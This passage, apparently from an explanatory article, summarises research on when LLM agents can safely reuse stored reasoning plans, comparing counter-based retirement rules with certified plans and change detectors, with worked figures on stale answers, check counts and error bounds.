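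The table shows the average number of checks needed to detect this change when both rules retire healthy plans about equally rarely.

| Average checks before retiring a healthy plan | Equal votes | Seven to one |
|---|---|---|
| About 160,000 | 232 | 41 |
| About 3 million | 716 | 54 |

Equal votes therefore make it much harder to reduce false retirements. They would be the best choice only if a stale plan failed as often as a healthy one succeeded, which here would mean the failure rate rising from 5% to 95%.

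Counters without a maximum also let a plan build up credit that can delay its removal. After 1,000 checks with 5% failures, a plan has about 900 more successes than failures. If it then starts failing 75% of the time, it loses an average of half a point per check and takes about 1,800 checks to use up the credit. If it fails only 25% of the time, the credit keeps growing. A plan with that failure rate has at least an 89% chance of never being removed under ExpeL's rule, and at least a 50% chance of never being flagged by ACE, a system that flags an item when its harmful votes equal or outnumber its helpful ones.

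The seven-to-one ratio isn't a general rule. For a rise from 5% to 90%, the same calculation gives about 1.3 to one. An operator has to estimate how often healthy plans fail and how often stale ones do, and the second rate is hard to know before any plan has gone stale. If the operator has only a range, the researchers recommend using its lower end.

### Stale answers in the experiments

The main benchmark in *Many Steps into One* has 300 question types, each requiring two to four linked facts. The researchers edited the underlying facts 24 times in each of three sequences and ran streams of 200,000 queries, with a few question types much more common than the rest. They checked a random 10% of answers. A stale answer is a wrong answer from a plan that was right when the system stored it. The table gives the number of stale answers per 10,000 queries when nobody told the system about the edits.

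| Model | ExpeL's counting rule | ACE's counting rule | Certified plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 967 | 946 | 72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 795 | 783 | 85 |
| Granite-8B | 657 | 650 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 298 | 294 | 42 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 480 | 445 | 51 |

The counters produced 7.0 to 13.5 times as many stale answers. These tests covered only the counting rules, with one vote per checked answer. The full ExpeL and ACE systems get their votes from a language model.

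An edit cut the accuracy of one plan for Qwen3-8B from 100% to 37%, below the 49% at which the plan was worth using. The change detector retired the plan on the fourth check after the edit, after 29 stale answers. But neither counter had retired it by the end of the stream, after 2,427 stale answers.

Built-up credit probably explains more of this gap than equal weighting does. Stale plans in the benchmark failed 75% to 90% of the time on average, so the best weights were often close to equal. An equal-vote counter with a maximum needed only about four to six times as many checks as the full detector. When the researchers replayed 156 cases of stale plans, the two counters without a maximum took about 60 times as long and left roughly half the plans in service at the end.

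Notices of edits help the system retire stale plans, but some edits are not announced. When the system relied on notices alone and 80% of edits were announced, it gave 125 stale answers per 10,000 queries. Adding the change detector reduced this to 13. When half the edits were announced, the detector reduced stale answers from 325 to 28 per 10,000 queries.

Reducing stale answers doesn't always improve overall performance much. With Qwen3-8B, the counters were right on about 61% to 62% of queries, compared with 64.8% for certified plans with full notice of edits. The certified system also made about 40% more model calls than the counters, because its plans spent time in shadow mode. In a test on real changes to Wikidata from 1992 to 2016, where only 3.3% of the answers to a typical question type changed each year, the counters were 3.5 percentage points more accurate. They put useful plans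 into use earlier, which outweighed their extra stale answers. On 521 programming tasks, by contrast, they gave 35 to 73 times as many stale answers as certified plans.

### How much reuse safety allows

A plan that spends a long time in shadow mode may go out of date before the system can use it. Suppose an operator wants to trust plans that are right 95% of the time, but accept only a 5% risk of trusting one that is right 80% of the time. The average evidence from each check of a good plan is

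0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.80) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.20) ≈ 0.094

The plan needs total evidence of ln(1 / 0.05) ≈ 3.0, which takes about 32 checks. If the system checks one use in ten, that means about 320 uses.

Suppose also that the facts change at random, once every 1,000 uses on average. A trusted plan is available only if the last change was more than 320 uses ago, which holds for e^(−320/1000), or about 73%, of uses. If the facts change every 100 uses on average, the share falls to 4%. Checking every use instead of one in ten would raise the 73% to 97%, but would require ten times as many checks.

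The researchers prove that, in their model, when the permitted risk is very small, no safe method can do essentially better than this in the worst case. At a practical risk level such as 5%, the formula is approximate.

The limit affects rare questions most. Suppose the popularity of question types falls with the square of their rank, so the second most common type is a quarter as common as the first. If each type's facts change once every 32,000 queries to the whole system, about 13% of queries still need fresh reasoning. Halving that share would take four times as many checks. A plan used once a week would take more than six years to reach 320 uses, and its facts would probably change before then.

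The result depends on several assumptions:

- Queries arrive at random at steady rates, and each has the same chance of a check.
- Facts change at random times at a constant rate, and each change makes the old plan invalid.
- Between changes, a plan's results are independent and its reliability stays the same.
- Each check gives one verdict on one plan, and the system has no other evidence about whether the plan is right.
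- Good plans are right exactly 95% of the time, which is the worst case.

Some of these numbers are pessimistic. A plan that never fails would need only 18 checks instead of 32. Evidence from similar plans could also help, as it does in Surplus, which lets reworded queries share their records. But the operator then has to assume that the plans are alike in whatever determines the right answer. For a rare plan, it may be more practical to have a person check the procedure itself, or to keep reasoning from scratch each time.

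### Harm before the alarm

A change can be detected from errors only after some errors have occurred. Priye and colleagues measured how quickly monitoring responds, using classifiers that sort user requests by intent. The target was again for at least 90% of served outputs to be correct.

In one set of tests, when requests that fitted none of the known intents rose to 30% of traffic, only 75.3% of served outputs were correct. Reweighting the old labelled cases with the true shares raised this to 93.5%, but the system then served only 45.5% of requests. With estimated shares, it served 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of those outputs were correct, which missed the target.

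Another set left the inputs unchanged and turned some confident, correct outputs into errors. This is a concept shift, so reweighting can't help. With 5% of these outputs changed, recalibrating on new labels brought accuracy back to 91.3%, but the system served only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no run produced a certificate, so the system abstained on every request.

The monitor labelled 5% of traffic and looked for a change at 40 checkpoints. When the shift affected 2.5% of the confident, correct outputs, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of runs. That matches 17 of 150 runs, with 30 runs for each of five classifiers.

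The harm this implies depends on whether a probe is any request or only a labelled one. If it is any request, the monitor had received about 100 labels after 2,000 probes. The shift would add up to 50 errors across all 2,000 requests, but at most two or three among the labelled ones, too few to stand out. If a probe is a labelled request, 2,000 probes correspond to 40,000 requests and up to 1,000 extra errors. In either case, the monitor usually hadn't raised an alarm by then.

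Operators can estimate the harm in advance:

extra errors before withdrawal ≈ increase in error rate × (checks needed / share of uses checked + uses during any label delay)

The seven-to-one detector needs about 41 checks to detect the change in the plan whose failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. If the system checks one use in ten, those checks take about 410 uses and allow about 82 extra errors. If labels arrive 1,000 uses late, the delay adds about 200 more. Checking every use with no label delay would reduce the total to about eight extra errors.

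A shop could probably correct 82 wrong orders, but even one failure in a car may cause a crash, so permission to reuse the policy has to depend on a check before each action, such as the braking-distance rule. Monitoring can then show whether that check still works, for example by comparing the car's measured braking with the deceleration the rule assumes.
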